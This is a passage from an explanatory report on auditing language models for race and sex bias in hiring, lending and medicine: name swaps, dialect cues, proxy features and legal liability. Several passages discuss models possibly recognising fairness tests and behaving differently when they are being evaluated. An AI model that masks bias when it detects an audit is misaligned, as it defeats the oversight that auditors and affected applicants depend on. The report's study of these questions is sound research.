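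The argument fails if changing race shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, because the college can then set a different pass mark for each group and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues' subtraction method for law students assumed this kind of constant shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant shifts are rare in practice. How much a decision-maker gives up to satisfy counterfactual fairness therefore depends heavily on equations that can't be determined from data.

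Path-specific fairness can also lead to a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues tried forbidding only the route from race through educational opportunity directly to test scores. This route might reflect access to test preparation. They allowed the route through academic preparation, but the best policy was again a lottery. When they added age, which race did not affect, the college could select by age under this definition but still not by test score.

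They also prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, almost every policy that meets such a definition has an alternative that would be preferred by everyone who values graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity. In the simulation, the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

A defender of counterfactual fairness could answer that these preferences count graduates and diversity but give no weight to an individual's claim not to lose a place because of race. Someone who values that claim might accept fewer graduates. However, the strict definition could require a hiring process that nearly ignores skill, which few people would accept. This is because sex can influence almost any detail of a résumé, and probably not by the same amount for everyone.

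This makes full counterfactual fairness a poor rule for designing the employer's screening process. This weakness matters less to an auditor, who needs only to show that one route the employer has no good reason to use, such as the women's college, changed the answer for a particular applicant, and doesn't have to find the best policy.

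## Tests that change a name or a stated trait

An auditor can test whether one detail changes a model's answer by changing only the applicant's name, which is easy to replace and has nothing to do with the job. Researchers have published many such tests of language models since 2023. Early tests gave conflicting results about which groups the models favoured, while most tests of newer models find small gaps or none.

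### How to run one

For the five-year question, a trait-swap test could go like this:

1. Take a résumé and remove whatever shows the applicant's sex.
2. Make two copies, and put a woman's name on one and a man's on the other.
3. Submit each copy several times, since a model can answer the same text differently.
4. If the model compares several applicants at once, shuffle their order.
5. Repeat with many résumés and many names, then compare the answers.

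Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications to teach in a Texas school district. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife. They then used new names to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. To check that the names conveyed the intended race and sex, they asked the models to identify both, and in most cases the answers matched more than 90% of the time.

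If the applications given Black and White names differ in strength, a model can look biased when it isn't, and the mismatch can go unnoticed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the researchers reworded their instructions as a check, but a fault in the schedule put the Black names on weaker applications. Black applicants averaged 3.01 out of 5 and White applicants 3.43, so the new wording seemed to have made five models biased. The same two sets of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording, which showed that the rewording had almost no effect.

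An auditor also has to know how often a model's answer changes when the same file is run again. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which a medical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns. If 9% of such an agent's answers change when the name is changed, the name may have had no effect. Young and Matthews reduce this random variation by giving both versions of a case the same seed, a number that sets the model's random choices.

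Only the pairs that receive different answers show which group a model favours. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 gave the two names different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. If race made no difference, these two counts would be roughly equal. The callback gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

Nobody could prove a 2-point gap from one round of hiring. With 500 women and 500 men, chance alone often produces a 3-point difference in pass rates. An auditor with access to the model can keep running pairs until they can tell a gap that small from chance.

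### What else a name tells the model

The method is much older than language models. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) traces it to the civil rights movement, when pairs of similar-looking testers of different races would seek the same home or job. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used made-up résumés instead of testers, sending them to employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that white-sounding names got callbacks about 9.7% of the time and Black-sounding names about 6.5%. A later experiment sent around 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

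A name is an imperfect stand-in for race or sex, because it can also suggest nationality, social class or age. For *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, researchers asked for names common among people born between 1970 and 2000, so that a name wouldn't make an applicant seem unusually old or young. Class is harder to hold constant. When Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much to offer for a house, some responses included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Salinas and colleagues say their test measures the effect of names and doesn't directly measure the effect of race, so they think it supports a claim of disparate impact better than one of disparate treatment.

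Using many names for each group prevents one odd name from determining the result, but it doesn't help if all the names for one group suggest lower incomes.

A model may also fail to connect a name with a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gave models prompts from users with Black-associated names and asked them to infer the user's race. Depending on the test, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of these prompts, and Llama 3.1 for between 4.7% and 11.2%. These rates are far below the 90% that Gaebler and colleagues found for job applications, so the strength of this kind of cue can vary between settings. An auditor who finds no effect of names should check that the model connected them with the intended group.

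A test can instead state the trait, for example by adding the line "Gender: Female". This removes doubt about what a name suggests, but few real résumés contain such a line, and it may make the model's answers more cautious. Salinas and colleagues reported that GPT-4 often refused to answer when the prompt stated a person's race.

### Four early audits that disagreed

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They wrote questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a work visa, and filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts.

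Their discrimination score compares the log odds of a "yes" for each group with the log odds for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of +1.0 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, but was less favourable to people over 60. The effects of race and gender were larger when the prompt stated them than when names implied them, although GPT-4's refusals suggest that stating a trait makes a model careful. With names, the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

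Gaebler and colleagues also found that models favoured women and minorities. The eight models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, generally rated the female, Black, Hispanic and Asian versions of the teaching applications moderately higher. In further tests with GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

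Salinas and colleagues got the opposite result, using some of the same models. They wrote 42 requests for advice, inserted 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times, collecting 168,000 responses from GPT-4. Each answer was to be a number, such as the price to offer for a used bicycle, a candidate's chance of winning an election or a starting salary. White men's names generally got the best numbers and Black women's names the worst, though predictions about basketball players favoured Black athletes. Five other models gave similar results.

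Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. An employer can use them to rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. They put names on 554 résumés, used three such models to compare them with 571 job descriptions, and looked at the closest 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

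### Why the directions differed

Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they switched to equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent racial preference may have been a preference for familiar names. That preference could still hurt Black applicants, because real applicants' names also differ in how common they are.

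The type of question probably matters too. Gaebler and colleagues asked how good a candidate was, while Salinas and colleagues mostly asked what would happen or what someone would accept. A model that has learned from text about an unequal society could estimate a lower salary for a Black woman and still rate her highly as a candidate. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment that fits this explanation. Two models preferred candidates with women's names when choosing among job candidates, but gave them lower salaries than equally qualified candidates with men's names.

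Models also seem to rely more on names when the prompt gives them little other information. Salinas and colleagues found that most gaps disappeared once the prompt included a relevant number, such as a car's book value or an applicant's previous salary. Descriptions without numbers had mixed effects and sometimes widened the gaps. The five-year question includes no such number unless the employer supplies one.

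Some of the disagreement may reflect the age of the models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 of them, and only GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, significantly favoured White or male names. The 13 later models showed either no clear racial gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women's names by 5.80 points. The researchers suggest that developers overcorrected for the old bias when training later models, then moved closer to neutral.

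That account is based on a single old model, and other audits of GPT-3.5 had different results. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. The model version and task details may matter as much as the year.

### Newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no significant gap by race or sex for GPT-5.4-mini, a model from March 2026. Several audits from later in 2026 had similar results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that models invented mostly male names for orthopaedic surgeons and mostly female names for obstetricians. Despite these stereotypes, the same models showed little or no average bias between groups when they matched applicants against a clear job description.

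Doctors in the United States have long given minority patients less pain relief, which makes medical decisions a useful comparison. Young and Matthews ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 descriptions of patients in pain, stating race and sex in some versions and giving only a name in others. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were all equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and the first of their two studies couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

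The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race did. The same White male patients got the higher dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* tested newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores of 572 CVs. Random variation between runs weakens this result. Across seven identical runs, Luna's usual top-five shortlists lost an average of 30% of their CVs, and Sol's lost 18%.

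In the same audit, JEV, which picks among fixed options without writing any text, gave nearly identical scores every time, so the researchers could detect small gaps. On a 100-point scale, it scored CVs with Asian names 0.11 points lower than CVs with White names, a statistically significant difference. Stating that the applicant was Asian had almost no effect. Some of Luna's estimated gaps were as large as JEV's, but its scores varied about eight times as much, so the researchers couldn't tell those gaps from chance.

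Some recent tests did find bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports stereotyped labels after names were swapped in 211 short biographies shown to 19 models. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points once they added realistic company details to a hiring prompt. Still, none of the hiring audits of newer models described here found a general preference for White or male names. These results suggest that a current model usually won't reject women because of their names, even if the employer with the five-year question hopes it will. Some models may instead disadvantage men and White applicants.

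### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Lukk suspected that much of the disagreement came from the format of the tests. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk wrote 600 requests for money to cover rent, medical bills or education, and had 14 models judge them in several ways. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side.

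When the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, the models overwhelmingly split a $10,000 fund equally. When the requests also described different situations, so that no single prompt looked like a test, the racial gap grew from $36 to $121. The reason a person needed money had a much larger effect than race or gender.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. It covered two models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers put the same 40 names on each of 12 applications per field. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

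The ranking test had a factorial design, covering every combination of two choices. The names in a set came from either four racial groups or one, and the applications either matched or differed in quality. In matched sets with names from one group, the applications differed only in the names and an irrelevant detail such as a hobby.

| Difference within the set | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words | Called a fairness test, from a list of options |
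|---|---|---|---|
| Race of the names | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality only | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The second row shows that the models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood varied, so they may simply give equal ranks to nearly identical applications when the instructions allow it. The ties in the top row are therefore weak evidence that the models are fair, or that they noticed the test and hid a prejudice. The models recognised both kinds of set as tests equally often, so the experiment can't show whether recognition contributed to the ties.

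The last two columns come from a separate session where the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 74% of sets with no racial difference, so offering it as an option clearly prompted that answer. When the models answered in their own words, they almost never described the disguised sets or single applications as fairness tests.

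The reversal did not appear. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a stricter standard, which none of the 36 met. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on the five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk had found. The gap in yes-or-no decisions on job applications was 0.2 percentage points.

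A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so the researchers planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. They also ran 600 more sets of job applications through all five models, which ruled out any penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 of a place in the ranking. The largest penalty in Lukk's rankings had been 0.067, for Asian applicants. The researchers' lending and medical rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

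The applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore give some of them a small advantage that has nothing to do with the names themselves.

This experiment doesn't show that Lukk was wrong about requests for aid. When the researchers ran Lukk's material through their five models, the results were in the same direction as the original ones but too imprecise to confirm them. The researchers also allowed ties, so a test that forces a strict order might still find a reversal.

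### What a null result leaves open

An employer accused of sex discrimination might cite these audits in its defence. The audits put an upper limit on how much the tested models rely directly on a name or a stated trait, but only for the tested question and format. Someone who asks the five-year question is using a different prompt, probably with longer résumés and perhaps with a different model. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* therefore advises companies to test their own systems on real applicant data, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

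Models might also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different bias, in which a model's own values influence its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced that bias in almost every model tested. It is an open question whether such a note would also reduce bias by race or sex in hiring. But an auditor who submits two résumés together with only the names changed is effectively telling the model that it is being tested.

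The average gap can also be zero when individuals are treated differently because of their sex. Suppose repeated runs confirm that, among the employer's 1,000 applicants, 40 rejected women would have passed if listed as men and 40 rejected men would have passed if listed as women. The average gap is zero, but sex decided the outcome for 80 people. Each of them could still use the rerun of their own résumé as evidence.

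Testing only the final answer can miss effects earlier in the process. Some employers have a model summarise each résumé for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* found that names affect how favourably models frame such summaries, and that the framing makes later hiring judgements less stable.

The most important limitation of a name test is that it varies only the name. A model that ignores names can still penalise women for something else on the résumé. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications they studied, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and models could still infer the applicants' race and sex.

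## Tests with indirect cues: dialect, neighbourhood and group-linked facts

Researchers test whether a model uses an unstated trait by changing an indirect cue, such as an applicant's dialect or neighbourhood. If the decision changes, the model may have inferred the trait and used it, or it may have responded to something else the cue indicates, such as income or education.

### One message in two dialects

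The best-known test uses African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and translated each into standard American English. One tweet about bad dreams ended with "they be feelin too real", and its translation with "they feel too real". Without ever mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and calculated how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also tested tweets that were not translations of each other, because people who speak differently often write about different things.

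Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models were less likely to associate jobs with speakers of African American English than with speakers of Standard American English. The jobs they linked least with African American English included professor, psychologist and economist, while those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard.

The researchers then invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another version, the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The models reacted to dialect, but these figures don't measure how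 much it would matter in a real trial, where the decision would not rest on one tweet.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant", but the words they associated most with the dialect were all negative. Those associations were more negative than the stereotypes Americans reported in any comparable survey since 1933. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, improved what the models said about African Americans but left their associations with the dialect roughly unchanged. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against it.

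This is some of the strongest evidence for the concealment argument. An employer could ask one of these models about Black applicants, get a reassuring answer, and still use the model to give lower ratings to people who write in African American English.

### Newer models

Later studies mostly confirm that models react to dialect, but their results differ on when. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When given one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard version better on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. The gaps mostly grew when the models were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the difference in scores divided by its standard deviation) rose by about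 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently.

Direct comparison had the opposite effect in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, where models ranked applications equally if only the names differed. But a change of dialect, unlike a change of name, also changes the writing being judged, and some of the traits describe the writing as much as the writer. When models rated tweets separately, their ratings of the two dialects differed most on articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and hardly at all on determination. In direct comparisons, however, DeepSeek-V3 also showed pronounced gaps for laziness and stupidity, which grammar can't justify.

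Stating the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias in these comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found more positive attitudes when a prompt mentioned race. Both findings could be right, since naming a dialect differs from naming a race, and developers may have trained models to be careful only about race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that labelling the dialect increased bias. In its decision tests, GPT-5 Mini showed the strongest effect, linking dialect speakers with being uneducated, although models also tended to treat them as friendlier.

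More capable models may simply be better at recognising who speaks in a certain way. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly models connected Straattaal, a way of speaking that mixes several languages, with names common among people with a migration background. On a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is the maximum, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while a smaller Qwen model scored close to 0. These scores are evidence of what the models can infer, but not of how they would treat a job applicant.

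Dialect can also work in the user's favour. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences about subjects such as race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. But they also gave dialect users more negative content on sensitive subjects.

An employer can't count on a better prompt to remove these effects. In one test in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), asking Claude Haiku to reason step by step led it to suggest software engineering for speakers of both dialects. The same technique made Llama 3.2 more biased.

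### Race, class or writing style

The main objection to these experiments is that a model may penalise non-standard grammar, or the poverty it associates with that grammar, rather than race. Postcodes are similarly ambiguous because they indicate both income and race. US discrimination law generally does not protect social class, and an employer may have good reasons to want standard written English, so a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment by race would have to answer this objection.

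Hofmann and colleagues also tested text with random errors and other dialects, including Appalachian English, which is spoken mainly by white people in a relatively poor part of the United States. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors adequately explained the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "be" for habitual actions, triggered the stereotypes on their own, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

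Translation could also have changed what the tweets meant. To check this, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translated tweets into standard English and back, and kept only those for which a model gave both dialect versions the same sentiment label, such as positive or negative. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement between the dialect and standard versions remained, so translation errors explain little of it. This check does not separate race from class.

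Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate group identity from prestige by including two kinds of Nigerian English. Educated people use Nigerian Standard English in formal settings, but many Nigerians look down on Nigerian Pidgin. If models reacted only to the speaker's race or nationality, they should treat the two alike. The researchers took 260 tweets in African American English and their standard American versions from an existing collection, and added versions in the two Nigerian varieties. They measured which adjectives ten models associated with the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

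When judging tenants, the models were about 20% more likely to associate negative adjectives with Nigerian Pidgin than with standard American English, but less likely to associate them with Nigerian Standard English. Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models penalised Nigerian Standard English when judging neighbours and roommates. However, they rely on an average that combines good and bad adjectives, and it fell mainly because the models used fewer bad ones. Their figures fit better with the models favouring Nigerian Standard English, the prestigious variety, in all three settings.

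Prestige explains only part of the pattern. Pidgin and African American English both have low prestige, but the models associated them with different stereotypes. For tenants, Pidgin increased the probability of "corrupt" and "lazy" most, while African American English increased that of "unstable" and "shady". For neighbours, Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign". A general penalty for nonstandard grammar would not produce these differences.

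Three things weaken these results. The effects were only modestly larger than those from swapping "likes red" for "likes blue". For Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" sometimes rose together, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested class and education without changing race. Two models rewrote complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three systems then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better. However, no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded 0.5 percentage points in the 1,000 complaints set aside for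 the main test. Changing important facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

Two versions of the same complaint still got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Most of this variation had little to do with the social group that the writing style suggested. Some rewrites changed facts by mistake. One checking model flagged important changes in 3.3% of rewrites and another in 11.7%, but decisions also differed among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

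Priest then tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the education gap by 94% and the class gap by 87%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system, Jev. An employer that standardised the language of résumés would therefore have to test the result.

Priest's complaints contained facts relevant to the decision, whereas Hofmann and colleagues' trials contained only a tweet. This may explain much of the difference between their results, since writing style may have very little effect on a model's decision in a detailed file, even if it has a large effect when the model has nothing else to go on.

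### Mortgages, homes and résumés

A lending experiment produced similar results. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five open models what interest rate to charge on 197 simulated mortgages. They stated the applicant's race in one version and gave only a university in another, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black. The table shows how much more the models charged the Black applicant or the Howard graduate, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

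| Model | University and credit score only | University and full application | Stated race and full application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 27 | 1 | 14 |
| Command R | −13 | 12 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 24 | 12 | 16 |

The gap shrank for most of the models when the full application added details such as income and existing debt. In all five, it was also smaller when the application gave the university than when it stated race, so the indirect cue did not reveal a stronger bias in these models. The remaining gaps could still matter. On the simulation's average loan of $285,000, a gap of 12 basis points is about $340 of interest in the first year. Three of the five models exceeded the gap of 6.5 basis points that Cook and Kazinnik cite for real lending after accounting for similar financial details.

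Averages can hide how often a model relied on the cue. Given the full application, Command R quoted different rates to the Howard and Brigham Young graduates in 51% of cases. But almost all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the models may have reacted to religion as well as race.

The cue can also be the name of someone other than the applicant. *MortarBench* (2026) had models read mortgage applicants' bank statements and identify payments from abroad. The researchers added payments that differed only in the payer's name. On average, the models classified payments from people with non-English names as foreign 58.3 percentage points more often than those from people with English names. A borrower who receives money from relatives with non-English names could therefore face extra questions about domestic payments.

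In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend postcodes to home buyers in four American cities. They stated the buyer's race, so the study did not test whether models infer it. In every city, at least one model steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered white buyers towards areas with more white residents. Steering was usually more common when buyers also described what they wanted, sometimes with words such as "safety" and "community". Models may therefore interpret the same request differently depending on the buyer's race.

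The closest test to the employer's 1,000 résumés is Tan and colleagues' study in Singapore, where languages, hobbies and activities indicated ethnicity and gender. Résumés suggesting Chinese men ranked first most often, while those suggesting Indian or Malay applicants tended to rank last. When the models scored each résumé separately, the men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups. Most name tests of newer models found no such preference for men. The order in the Singapore study was similar for male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral jobs, so it is unlikely that the models were only rewarding useful skills.

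### How much weight a fact deserves

All these tests measure whether a decision changes, but a change is sometimes justified. Suppose 60% of an employer's past staff who lived within ten miles stayed five years, compared with 50% of those who lived further away. These records would support a model's chance of answering "Yes" being 10 percentage points lower for applicants who live further away. If the chance of a "Yes" falls from 70% to 40%, 20 of the 30 points are unwarranted.

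Suppose that 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live within ten miles. The warranted weight produces "Yes" rates of 56% and 53%, a racial gap of 3 points. The excessive weight produces rates of 58% and 49%, a gap of 9 points. If distance did not predict staying, even the smaller gap would be unwarranted. An auditor who changed only the applicant's address would see the same 30-point drop whether or not distance predicted staying.

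Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, designed an audit that can distinguish these cases. They gave four models descriptions of two simulated patients and asked which should have priority. Some numbers in each description always affected the patient's true risk. Others tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled whether these numbers predicted risk. The prompt never mentioned the groups.

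For one patient in each pair, Wu and Xiao replaced the group-linked numbers with the values the patient would have had in the other group, and left everything else unchanged. They define reliance as the resulting change in the chance that the model picks that patient. They then made the same replacement with two benchmarks. The first was the rule that generated the risks, which shows the correct weight for those numbers. The second was a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same 80 example patients the model had seen. The regression shows what someone could reasonably learn from so few examples.

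When the group-linked numbers carried no information, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but all four models still used them. The table gives the models' reliance in percentage points, first with ordinary numbers and then with the values sorted into four categories.

| Model | Numbers | "Level 1" to "level 4" | Arbitrary two-letter codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
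| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The models relied more on the levels than on the codes, even though both contained the same information. For DeepSeek, the difference could be due to chance. The models seem to have treated a higher value as a sign of greater need. One group had higher values, so this favoured that group even if the models never inferred that the groups existed. A model can therefore disadvantage a group without inferring anyone's race or sex, a possibility the concealment argument leaves out.

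Wu and Xiao then made the group-linked numbers increasingly useful. The regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points. For each point of that rise, the reliance of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an average of only 0.05 points. In a repeated test, GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by 0.28. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the numbers were useless and 21 when the regression's was 23, so it was about right in the second case only by coincidence.

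In one set of tests, the models' reliance differed by 16.7 points but their accuracy by only about two, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Labels were not a reliable guide either. Labelling the same numbers as facts about neighbourhoods and occupations cut Sonnet's reliance by 20.7 points when it had no examples, but after 80 examples its reliance under those labels was back up to 18.6 points.

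Most of this evidence comes from invented patients, and Wu and Xiao did not test whether people misread scales in the same way. They also tested Sonnet on real hospital records, using how patients paid and where they were admitted from as the group-linked facts. Replacing these with values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But changing only the payer, from a private insurer to Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes), moved its choices by 40.3 points, while the rule Wu and Xiao had set supported a change of 10.4 points.

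### Accurate weight can still be unlawful

Wu and Xiao leave open whether a particular use of a fact is lawful, and a model's accuracy does not answer that question. In the invented staff records, attending the women's college predicted who stayed only because it indicated sex. A model that marked the college's graduates down by 5 points would match those records, but the whole deduction would be based on sex.

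Under *Manhart*, an employer that chose the college as a criterion because it indicates sex would be liable for disparate treatment, even if the prediction were accurate. If the employer didn't know what the model was doing, US law would probably treat the case as disparate impact.

Distance is easier to defend if it predicts staying for reasons unrelated to race. The employer might still have to justify the 3-point gap under disparate impact law, but it would find the other 6 points much harder to defend, because its records don't support the extra weight that produced them. According to Sharma, lending companies typically remove any feature they identify as a proxy, even though their predictions get worse. This means they often don't rely on accuracy as a defence.

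## Who answers for a model's decision, and what records must exist

An employer that cannot justify the weight its model gave to distance may say that the model, not anyone at the company, chose that weight. This is laundering in the sense of shifting blame. McMahon refused to let the government blame ChatGPT in the humanities case. Experiments suggest that many other people are more lenient, and that people behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine.

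### How people judge the company

Amazon once built a hiring tool that marked down résumés naming women's colleges, but scrapped the tool and said it had never used it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues adapted the case into a story about an invented company that hires almost no women because the first screener rates them low. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, others that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73.4 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm.

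The difference was not statistically significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers recruited more. The difference was clear among the final 770, and five further studies had the same result. In another experiment, 225 men read that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination under Title VII. The men rated the company's liability at 66.6 when the specialist had screened the women out and 49.1 when the algorithm had.

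These men may have been right, since they had read that the claim requires intent, and a self-learning algorithm's decision is weaker evidence of intent than a person's. But the women in both versions had lost the same jobs for the same reason, so the company benefited from using the algorithm.

Before they learned of any discrimination, participants were angrier with a company that screened applicants by algorithm than with one that used a person. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result about motives, from four studies with 1,252 people. A company therefore can't rely on the public to excuse it for an algorithm's decisions.

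An employer that asks the five-year question is also more directly involved in the outcome than the invented company was, because the employer wrote the question. Bigman and colleagues found that participants were more outraged when they read that sexist programmers had created the algorithm. A plaintiff's lawyer would have good reason to focus on the person who typed the prompt and say little about the model.

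### How people behave when a machine fills in the details

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the person giving the instructions. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. The share who stayed honest depended heavily on how they instructed the program:

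| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to face the fact that they are lying, much as an employer who types "women's college" into a search box has to face the fact that they are discriminating. Turning a dial towards profit is more comfortable because the program works out how to cheat. This contrast is the best evidence that people who would not write the explicit rule are tempted to give a vague instruction.

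It's less clear that a prompt has the same effect. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. In the die-roll task, they requested no more cheating from machines than from people. But a prompt can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as the dial, so an employer who wants to avoid being explicit can write a vague one.

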